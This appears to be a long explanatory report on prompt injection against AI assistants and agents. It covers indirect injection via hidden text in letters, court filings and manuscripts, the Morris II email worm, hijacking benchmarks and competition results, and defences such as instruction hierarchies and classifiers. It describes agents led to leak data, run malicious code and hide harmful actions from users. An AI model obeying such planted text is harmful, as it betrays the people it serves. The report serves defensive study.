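To help the model tell the pieces of its input apart, developers place marker tokens between them and train it to follow instructions after some markers more readily than after others. But the markers are tokens too, and they only shift the probabilities of the model's outputs. Nothing checks whether whoever wrote a sentence was entitled to influence the answer. An operating system, by contrast, checks a user's permissions before deleting a file, however the request is worded.

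Models are trained to prefer system-level instructions, but they don't do so reliably. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites research in which models generally prioritized system-level instructions yet gave disproportionate weight to instructions late in the sequence, especially ones that resembled a user's request. A retrieved letter often appears late in the sequence, so instructions in it can get this extra weight. Lin (2025) says in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that hidden instructions are more effective when attackers imitate the markup that separates one speaker from another.

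Suppose a claimant emails the benefits office a letter about her change of address. In the middle, she adds a sentence asking any software that summarises the letter to mention that she is a keen beekeeper. The prompt then has three parts:

| Part | Author | Content | Entitled to instruct the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's designer | Summarise letters briefly for staff | Yes |
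| Question | The clerk | What is this letter about? | Yes, within the designer's rules |
| Retrieved letter | The claimant | A new address, and the request about beekeeping | No |

The model receives the content with markers between the parts, but nothing enforces the last column. Without the planted sentence, the model would probably write that the claimant has moved and wants the office to update her record. With it, the model may add that she is a keen beekeeper. The planted sentence might, for example, raise the probability of a remark about bees from almost zero to 0.6. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the remark would appear in about six summaries out of ten, so the same letter can succeed in one run and fail in another.

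The clerk can't detect the problem from the summary, because the summary could be the same if the claimant had really described her bees. The clerk may not find the sentence in the letter either. If the claimant typed it in white on a white page, the clerk won't see it, but software that extracts text from a document usually keeps the characters and discards their colour. A remark about bees in the summary is harmless, but a remark that all the supporting documents are in order could affect a payment.

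### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The beekeeping letter is an indirect injection, because the attacker put the instruction in material that the assistant reads for somebody else. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the assistant himself. The dishonest clerk might do this to make the assistant ignore its designer's rule that it may discuss only the cases assigned to him. If he instead tries to get past the model developer's rules, such as a rule against helping with fraud, he is attempting a jailbreak. Direct injection and jailbreaks overlap a good deal, and one message can attempt both. In an indirect injection, the user is usually a victim and may not notice the attack.

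Not everyone uses the words this way. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits a company called Preamble with discovering the attack in May of that year. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, a March 2026 report by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, traces research on prompt injection to 2013. That date must refer to something broader, since chatbots of this kind did not exist then. The summary also says the report counts attempts to override a model's safeguards as direct prompt injection, but *CIS Report Warns* (2026), a CIS announcement from earlier the same month, uses "jailbreak" for that technique.

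Other definitions differ more. The entry *Prompt injection* in a catalogue of AI security threats covers only malicious prompts from users, which would exclude the claimant's letter. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C defines the problem by the developer's mistake of joining trusted instructions to untrusted content and then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary separated them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where he is technical director for platforms research, published his argument in December 2025.

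These differences matter to a buyer because a supplier could honestly report that its assistant resists prompt injection after testing only what users type. The benefits office would still not know whether the assistant resists instructions contained in letters.

### From a false summary to an unauthorised action

The mildest result of prompt injection is inappropriate or false output. Lin recounts that in March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. The harm depends on whether the reader trusts the output. An obviously strange remark wastes a minute of a clerk's time, but a clerk who believes a false statement about a claimant's documents may approve a fraudulent claim.

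A data leak is more serious. It requires the model to have access to confidential information and a way for its output to reach the attacker. The benefits assistant meets both conditions, since it searches case files and sends replies to strangers. Help Net Security describes a demonstration called GeminiJack, which placed hostile instructions in ordinary office material such as a shared document or calendar entry. When an employee's search retrieved them, Google's assistant sent company data to an outside server. Google later separated two of the products involved. In another demonstration, hidden instructions in a documentation page caused a coding assistant to send out pieces of code and access-key data. The tool's default list of approved destinations included the service that received the data.

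The most serious result is an unauthorised action. This usually requires tools, since in a chatbot without them the same error would only produce a bad sentence. A model requests a tool by writing text in a set format, such as the name of the email function followed by an address and a message. If the claimant's letter causes the model to write such a request in the middle of a summary, the surrounding software will treat it as it would if the clerk had asked for an email. Unless something else stops it, the software will send the message with the assistant's own permissions.

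The attacker does not have to break into anything. *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA, explains that the attack misuses access the AI system already has. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, acknowledges researchers' demonstrations against two of its coding assistants. If a user with an open chat session asked the assistant to examine a malicious file, the assistant could run certain commands without asking for confirmation.

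David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the assistant can. A real attacker could usually do less, because he has to get the model to comply and often has to guess which tools it has. The assumption is still sensible for deciding which tools to connect. Under it, the benefits office would ask whether it would let everyone who writes to it search the case files.

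### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language in which most business software queries its databases. To find the claims of somebody named Smith, a program might send this query:

SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = 'Smith'

Early websites often built such queries by pasting a visitor's input between the quotation marks. A visitor who typed a quotation mark could end the surname early and add more SQL, which the database would run as part of the query. For example, a visitor who added a condition that was true of every row might receive the whole table.

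Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which a placeholder stands for the visitor's text:

SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = ?

The database first parses this query, which fixes the table to search and the comparison to make. It receives the surname separately and treats it only as a value to compare. If a visitor types SQL into the box, the database searches for a person with that text as a surname. The protection does not depend on detecting malicious text, so it works even against attacks nobody has thought of.

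Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, since in both cases a system treats data as instructions. David C worries that experienced web developers will therefore expect a similar fix. A database already handles queries and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". There is no point at which the model stops reading instructions and starts treating the remaining text as data. Training and markers impose the distinction on a system that lacks it, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

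He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program with special privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so developers should limit the damage it can do and not use it where the remaining risk is intolerable.

This argument applies to current models and doesn't prove that a better design is impossible. Researchers are already trying to give instructions and data separate channels. But better labelling would not fully solve the problem, because an assistant has to interpret a letter, whereas a database can compare a surname without interpreting it. Letters also contain legitimate requests, such as the claimant's request that the office write to her new address, which should affect the reply. Even a model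 that could identify exactly which tokens came from the letter would have to determine how much each should influence its answer.

Court filings are an extreme case because they are full of orders. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article that also promotes a detector of hidden instructions, says the detector's makers had to distinguish orders to the machine from routine legal ones, such as an order to summon a party.

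The problem is smaller when the task is narrow. If the software accepts only one of five categories from the model and discards everything else, a hostile letter can at worst end up in the wrong category. David C's pessimism applies most to general assistants, which are also what organisations are buying. By his account, SQL injection became common because websites came to depend on databases before most had adopted any protection. Attacks peaked around 2010, and he fears a similar wave of breaches as developers put language models into most applications.

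### Instructions that persist

An injected instruction often disappears when the conversation ends, because the software discards the prompt. It can last much longer if the software saves the text and retrieves it again. A typical retrieval system converts each stored document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with each new question, then adds to the prompt the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. An attacker who gets one document into the store can therefore affect the answers to later questions from people he has never contacted.

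Some assistants also keep a memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later prompts. If an injected instruction makes the model write a false note, that note will look like the assistant's own work in later prompts, with no sign of where it came from. The CIS report warns that such changes can persist across sessions and spread to other applications that use the same data. *AgentWorm* (2026) attributes part of the problem to "flat context trust", meaning that an agent trusts everything in its prompt about equally and may mistake a hostile message for a legitimate update from another agent.

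None of this changes the model's weights, which is the main difference from the data poisoning described earlier. A poisoned training document may take years to reach the benefits office, and then affects everyone who uses the model. A poisoned letter in the office's own store can take effect as soon as the software indexes it, but only for that office, and only when the software retrieves it to answer a question. An administrator who finds the letter can delete it without retraining anything, but would also have to find every memory note and outgoing email the assistant wrote under its influence. Retrieval poisoning also includes stored documents that mislead the model without giving it any instruction, as the Pravda network's articles may have done to chatbots that searched the web, but this is not prompt injection in the strict sense.

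The best-known example of persistence is a demonstration called Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an email assistant that stored every message, retrieved relevant old ones and answered new mail automatically. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email that tells the model to copy the email's instructions into its reply and to add personal details from other messages in the prompt.
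2. The first victim's assistant stores the email.
3. Another person writes to the first victim, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background.
4. The model follows the instructions, so the automatic reply contains both the personal details and a copy of the attack.
5. The other person's assistant stores the reply, and the process can begin again there.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on virtual machines with 50 real emails from one researcher's account. They took each of the 25 received emails in turn as the new message and kept the other 49 in the store, along with the attack email. To spread, the attack had to be among the k retrieved emails, and the model then had to copy the instructions exactly and leak at least one personal detail. The chance of spreading is the product of these two rates. With Google's Gemini Pro, the results depended heavily on k:

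| Emails retrieved (k) | Attack email among them | Model copied the attack and leaked data | Attack spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 emails |

Retrieving more emails made it more likely that the attack was in the prompt but less likely that the model would carry it out. The retrieval rates depend heavily on the mailbox's small size. Picking 5 to 15 emails at random from 50 would have included the attack 10–30% of the time, and the retrieval system chose it less often than that. In a mailbox of several thousand messages, the attack would rarely be retrieved unless the attacker wrote it to match what the victim's correspondents often discuss.

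A later version used more realistic data, drawn from 2,000 messages by 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which also describes the data. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each assistant infected 20 more within one to three days. At a rate of one in five, infecting 20 assistants would take about 100 messages, which implies assistants that write and send dozens of emails a day with nobody checking them. Researchers have since demonstrated worms that spread between agents, but Morris II itself never ran on a public email system.

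### Attempts outside the laboratory

In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive instruction into Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers were already using in a popular code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's build process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. According to Tenable's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-8217*, the code ran when the extension started and was supposed to call Amazon's command-line assistant. The CIS report adds that the instruction was for the agent to delete files, shut down servers and erase cloud data.

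The attack failed because the code contained a syntax error, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. It was a real attack, although Help Net Security groups it with proof-of-concept scenarios. It was unusual for a prompt injection because the attacker got in through a conventional weakness, a badly configured token, and could have shipped ordinary destructive code the same way. Using the agent might have saved him from writing commands for each victim's computer. Better handling of the token would have stopped him even if the model was easy to confuse.

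Researchers have also attempted prompt injection in real peer review, and it required no technical skill. *Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025 that manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions, in white or microscopic type, for any language model that a reviewer might use. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the desired review, including minor weaknesses to mention. Eighteen is a lower bound, because the search could find only familiar wording and authors could easily have removed the text before posting a public version.

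Some defenders of the practice called it a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin replies convincingly that a trap would work just as well with a neutral instruction, such as asking for a review of some other paper, but these instructions consistently favoured the author. Many were nearly identical, so some authors may have copied them without much thought.

It is much less clear that the hidden text worked, and Lin identifies no actual review that it changed. He cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own informal test, hidden text had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. This suggests that a reviewer's own request can sometimes outweigh the planted one.

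The clearest government cases of 2026 come from Brazil, where courts have begun using AI to sort and analyse filings. Correio Braziliense's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026), a BBC News Brasil report, describes a petition filed in São Paulo in 2025 that contained instructions in white text on a white page for any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief and to summon the defendant. The court found the text in May 2026. According to the court's account in Sampi's *Fraude com IA em ações judiciais faz Justiça punir advogado em SP* (2026), judges discovered such text in several petitions from one lawyer while using AI tools under supervision. Brazilian rules require a person to review the output and prohibit automated rulings. One judge rejected the lawyer's claims and fined him ten times the minimum monthly wage.

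By October, according to Estado de Minas, prompt injection had reached both of the country's highest courts. The Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case because its lawyer had signed an appeal containing a hidden command. The Supreme Federal Court fined two lawyers within days of each other. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the first lawyer admitted the tactic, while the judge in charge of the case denied using AI for his votes.

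Hidden text in a court filing may be aimed at someone other than the court. In the Brazilian state of Pará, a labour judge fined two lawyers R$84,200 over hidden text in a petition. The text instructed an AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the opposing lawyer's job, so the text seems better suited to an AI assistant that the other side might use to draft its response. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, instead describes an attack on the labour court's own system, Galileu. The two lawyers said that they had wanted to protect their client from AI.

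All of these attempts were real, but none of the reports identifies a ruling that the hidden text changed. The reports come from filings in which somebody noticed the text, and successful attempts are presumably less likely to be discovered. In Minas Gerais, the opposing party's lawyers found the text and told the judge. A Connecticut court sanctioned a plaintiff for hiding instructions in his filings, even though it does not use AI, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026). An attacker who expects nobody to notice has almost nothing to lose by trying, so he doesn't need to know whether his target uses a language model.

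### Exposure in American state governments

American state governments now use enough generative AI to make prompt injection worthwhile for attackers. In a 2025 survey cited in the Center for Internet Security (CIS) report, 82% of 51 state and territorial chief information officers said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Common uses include summarising documents and answering emails, which bring outsiders' text into the prompt. *Prompt Injections* (2026), the CIS web page that introduces the report, calls the attacks "likely an increasing threat" to state and local governments and says hostile groups are already testing them.

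*New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (Center for Internet Security, 2026) quotes an official at the organisation who goes further and calls the risk "real and immediate". CIS sells security testing, and several of the report's main examples are researchers' demonstrations against companies' products, so its evidence is stronger on exposure than on harm to governments. The 82% is also a share of officials, not of employees or systems. A state where staff occasionally paste their own notes into a chatbot counts the same as one where an agent reads incoming mail and updates case files, although an outsider could attack the second far more easily.

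## How governments test models against prompt injection

Court cases show that people attempt prompt injection, but not how often it works, because nobody knows how many hidden instructions went unnoticed. Government institutes and AI companies therefore measure the success rate in simulations, where testers plant every hidden instruction themselves and can check what the model does next.

### The parts of a test

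AgentDojo, a widely used simulation from researchers at ETH Zurich, gives an agent imitation software tools in one of four settings: a bank, a travel-booking system, the messaging service Slack, or an office workspace with email, a calendar and files. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 security test cases.

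Each test case combines a user task with an injection task. The user task might be to summarise the unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. The injection task is what the attacker wants, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The test then runs as follows:

1. The testers write the attacker's instruction where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email.
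2. The agent receives the user task and starts calling tools.
3. A tool returns the email, which puts the planted instruction into the prompt.
4. The agent carries on until it finishes or gives up.
5. A program inspects the simulated workspace to see whether the summary reached the team leader and whether the calendar left the building.

The last step produces two scores, the share of user tasks completed and the attack success rate. Both are needed because an agent can resist attacks simply by doing less of everything. An agent that refused to open any email, for example, would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 user tasks and 10 of 100 injection tasks, while another completes 20 and 2. The second agent's attack success rate is five times lower, but this may be only because it completes fewer tasks of any kind.

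AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task directly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent fails even then, its failure to carry out the task under attack is a sign of inability rather than resistance.

Testers also have to choose how much randomness to allow. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. This makes results easier to reproduce but hides the possibility that an email that failed once would succeed on a second try.

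### The 2025 baseline

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, published a study of agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since changed its name again, and its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, but the publications discussed here use the name CAISI.

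CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested agents built on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo's own results. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the office workspace. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks written for the office workspace also worked in the other three settings.

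Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% mainly reflected the age of the attacks. Both figures are for a single attempt. The red-teamers adapted their attacks before the final test, not during it, and CAISI mentions no filters or other defences around the model.

CAISI also added more dangerous injection tasks, such as downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, and frequently got the agent to carry them out. It examined five injection tasks more closely and found an average success rate of 57%. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. An average over such different tasks is of little use for judging risk. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could let an attacker take over the computer, which is a far greater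 concern for a buyer than the harmless email.

### What repeated attempts add

CAISI then ran each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, predicts a much larger rise. With a success rate of p = 0.57 per attempt and k = 25 attempts, it gives 1 − 0.43^25, or almost 100%.

The most likely reason is that 57% is an average of very different chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of the five tasks succeed 90% of the time, one succeeds 15% of the time and one never succeeds. The average is 57%. After 25 attempts, the first three have almost certainly succeeded, the fourth has succeeded with probability 1 − 0.85^25, or 98%, and the fifth has still failed. The new average is 80%, the same as CAISI's result. The calculation therefore has to use each case's own chance, pᵢ, and take the average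 at the end:

average over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

This can never be higher than the simple formula's result, because extra attempts add nothing in cases where an attack has already succeeded and little in cases where attacks rarely succeed.

Later tests fit the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rows below come from different tests, so readers can use them to check the formula but not to compare the models.

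| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at 10 attempts and badly wrong at 100, by which time mostly hard cases remain.

A real attacker can do better than CAISI's 25 identical attempts by changing the wording. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model with 174 prompts and estimates that ten differently worded attempts would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for repeating the same prompt. The model was very easy to fool either way, and the margins of error overlap. The direction of the difference still makes sense, since rewording an attack that never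 succeeds can make it work some of the time.

### The Gray Swan competitions

A public competition can try more attacks than a few red-teamers can in a few days. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored one that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and made every model break its rules in every type of behaviour tested.

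The participants saw the agent's response immediately, so they could adapt their attack and try again. They averaged about 900 attempts each. The agents had explicit policies to follow, and the participants did not know which model they were attacking. Direct attacks through the chat window, some of them jailbreaks, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Indirect injections, which are the relevant threat for a document assistant that reads strangers' letters, succeeded 27.1% of the time.

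The overall success rate was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The published rate is presumably higher because it counts successes per user session, and a session can contain several attempts.

Gray Swan and the UK institute later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them unchanged against 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attacks most models did so on nearly 100%. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request swapped, worked for 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

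GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. The models also differed in their training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. It does show that a buyer can't infer resistance to attack from size or general ability. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant and had almost no effect on o3-mini.

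A second competition, in late 2025, covered only indirect injection and defined success more strictly. The agent had to carry out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also conceal it in its final answer to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants. Success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could adapt their attacks and were not limited to a small, fixed number of attempts, and the organisers had turned off most models' ability to reason before answering.

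The models, scenarios, denominator and definition of success had all changed since the spring, so the drop from 27.1% to these rates doesn't mean that agents had become several times safer.

Attacks again transferred unevenly between models. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker might therefore benefit from practising on the most resistant model available. It remained unclear whether more capable models are harder to attack. Within the Claude family they were, but across all the models the correlation between capability and attack success was only −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

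### Current models

Governments have published less about the newest models than developers have. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mostly summarises the late-2025 competition. It also cites an evaluation in which CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones, for example into sending phishing emails or leaking login credentials. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that the UK institute keeps much of its research private and that its red team had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The newspaper's examples are mainly jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence about planted instructions.

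The institutes also contribute through Gray Swan's competition, which is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

Most current figures come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. On the same test, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the comparison includes other companies' models, it presumably leaves out the filters that Anthropic puts around its own products. A model can also withstand 15 replays of known attacks much more easily than 15 tries by someone who learns from each failure, so the 2.0% isn't necessarily the success rate of a skilled attacker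 who adapts.

Safeguards outside the model can change the result greatly. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 31% for an Anthropic browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 before the company's safeguards were applied. Anthropic's tests included 129 browser environments, whereas OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal set involving connectors, which link a model to outside services. A buyer would therefore learn very little about which agent was safer by comparing the two companies' headline rates.

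The same model can have several attack success rates, depending on the test and how successes are counted, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of them. Participants in the late-2025 competition succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. In the Gray Swan benchmark that The Decoder describes, which used attacks chosen for their strength, the rate was 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred.

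Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by autumn 2026, replayed attacks from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To find out whether the problem was nearly solved, the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, built 100 new scenarios and had a group of AI agents search for attacks together, sharing notes and learning from each result. For example, the agents might try to make a tutoring assistant record a blood-pressure reading that the user had never mentioned. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant called the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

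The table below shows the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first 150 attempts succeeded. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's safety classifiers and other defences outside the model.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% |
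| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

When allowed the full 320 attempts, the strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios. Newer Gemini models were generally harder to attack, but they were also better attackers.

The attacker's goals in this experiment were mostly harmless, so the 34% is not a rate of successful harm. A model that records a false blood-pressure reading might still refuse to send out a client's file. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model ignores instructions it shouldn't follow or merely recognises dangerous ones. They also point out that harmless steps can add up to a harmful action, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

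In a smaller experiment with Google's external defences switched on, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. An existing open-source attack succeeded in 2. These rates are lower than those in the table, but the defences may not be the reason, because the tasks, the attacking model and the number of attempts also differed.

### Why a low rate is not an upper bound

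Gemini 4 Argon's row in the table shows the central weakness of these tests, which is that their results apply only to the attackers used. If a tester had used only the weaker attackers and recorded no successes in 100 scenarios, the tester could have claimed with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 3%. An attacker with a true success rate of 3% would fail in all 100 only about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. But the stronger attacker reached 13% on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. The confidence calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of scenarios.

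Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while most real attackers know less. But the rates are an upper bound only for attackers no more skilful than the participants, and skill mattered a lot. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with minimal changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. Without those four people, the measured rates might have been lower for every model.

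A very large set of attacks can still lack variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but in three of four comparisons, agents retrained on the larger set were easier to hijack than those retrained on the smaller one. The researchers think many of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks. The worst-case comparison used only 40 tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a good reason to ask a supplier how many kinds of attack it tried, as well as how many attacks.

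Low success rates on replayed attacks may also overstate a model's robustness. Gray Swan shares competition data with developers so that they can make their models more robust. This is sensible, but a later model may resist the replayed attacks partly because its developer trained it on similar ones. If so, a rate below 1% shows that the developer has dealt with last year's attacks, but not that the model would resist new ones.

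Tests can also exaggerate the danger. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, the attacker could make up to 320 attempts and received a score after each one. A claimant who writes to the benefits office doesn't see what the assistant did with her letter, and sending 320 strange letters would attract attention. The foreign intelligence service is in a better position because it can rent or download the same model, build an imitation of the office's assistant, practise privately and send only the letter that worked. Its imitation would be less accurate if it didn't know the office's tools and filters, but attacks in these tests have transferred between models and settings well enough that it wouldn't need a perfect copy.

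Many of these tests also measure a model in a simulated setting, while the office runs a complete product with its own permissions and filters. Gray Swan has begun to address this gap with a three-week public contest that offers large prizes for indirect injections against deployed agent software.

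## Defences against prompt injection and their limits

Developers can defend the benefits office's assistant against hostile letters by training the model to ignore instructions in them. Without changing the model, they can also use other software to screen what it reads and writes, or design the system so that a letter cannot determine the assistant's actions. Only the last approach comes close to a guarantee, but it makes the assistant less useful.

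### Training a model to rank instructions

Many current models are trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions. The system prompt normally outranks the user, and the user outranks anything a tool returns. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first version appeared in 2024, had three levels and used GPT-3.5. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels.

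To teach the ranking, a developer writes training examples in which instructions from different levels conflict, and rewards the model for following the higher-level one. For example, the system prompt might contain an instruction to write a short summary, while a letter contains an instruction to write a poem. The model gets a high score for the summary and a low one for the poem.

Two easier methods change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the outside text to indicate its source to the model, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text.

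Ranking text by privilege works only as well as the text is labelled. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more influence to any passage the software labels as privileged. If the assistant follows instructions in a hostile letter to save a note, and the software later presents that note as part of the system prompt, this training will help the attacker.

Correct labels are not enough either. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to lower-ranked requests, and calls the boundary brittle. A ranking also resolves only conflicts between instructions. A letter falsely stating that all supporting documents are in order contains no instruction, so the ranking does not apply to it.

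### Screening what goes in and out

A classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the assistant, that labels text as safe or hostile. The office could run one on each letter before the assistant reads it, or on each answer before anyone acts on it. This requires no change to the assistant, so it suits a buyer who rents a model and can't retrain it.

The classifier has to recognise hostile text from its content, the same difficulty that caused filters for poisoned training data to fail. Ordinary letters also contain requests, so a classifier that flags anything resembling an instruction will block letters that the assistant needs.

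Some detectors look instead for the text's effect on the model. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. DataSentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably diverted it. Both methods work best if the attacker doesn't know about the test.

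Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objects to relying on detectors that are right only most of the time. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), he writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. His argument is persuasive when attackers can keep trying, but a classifier may still be worth having against a claimant who copies a well-known trick into a single letter.

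### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

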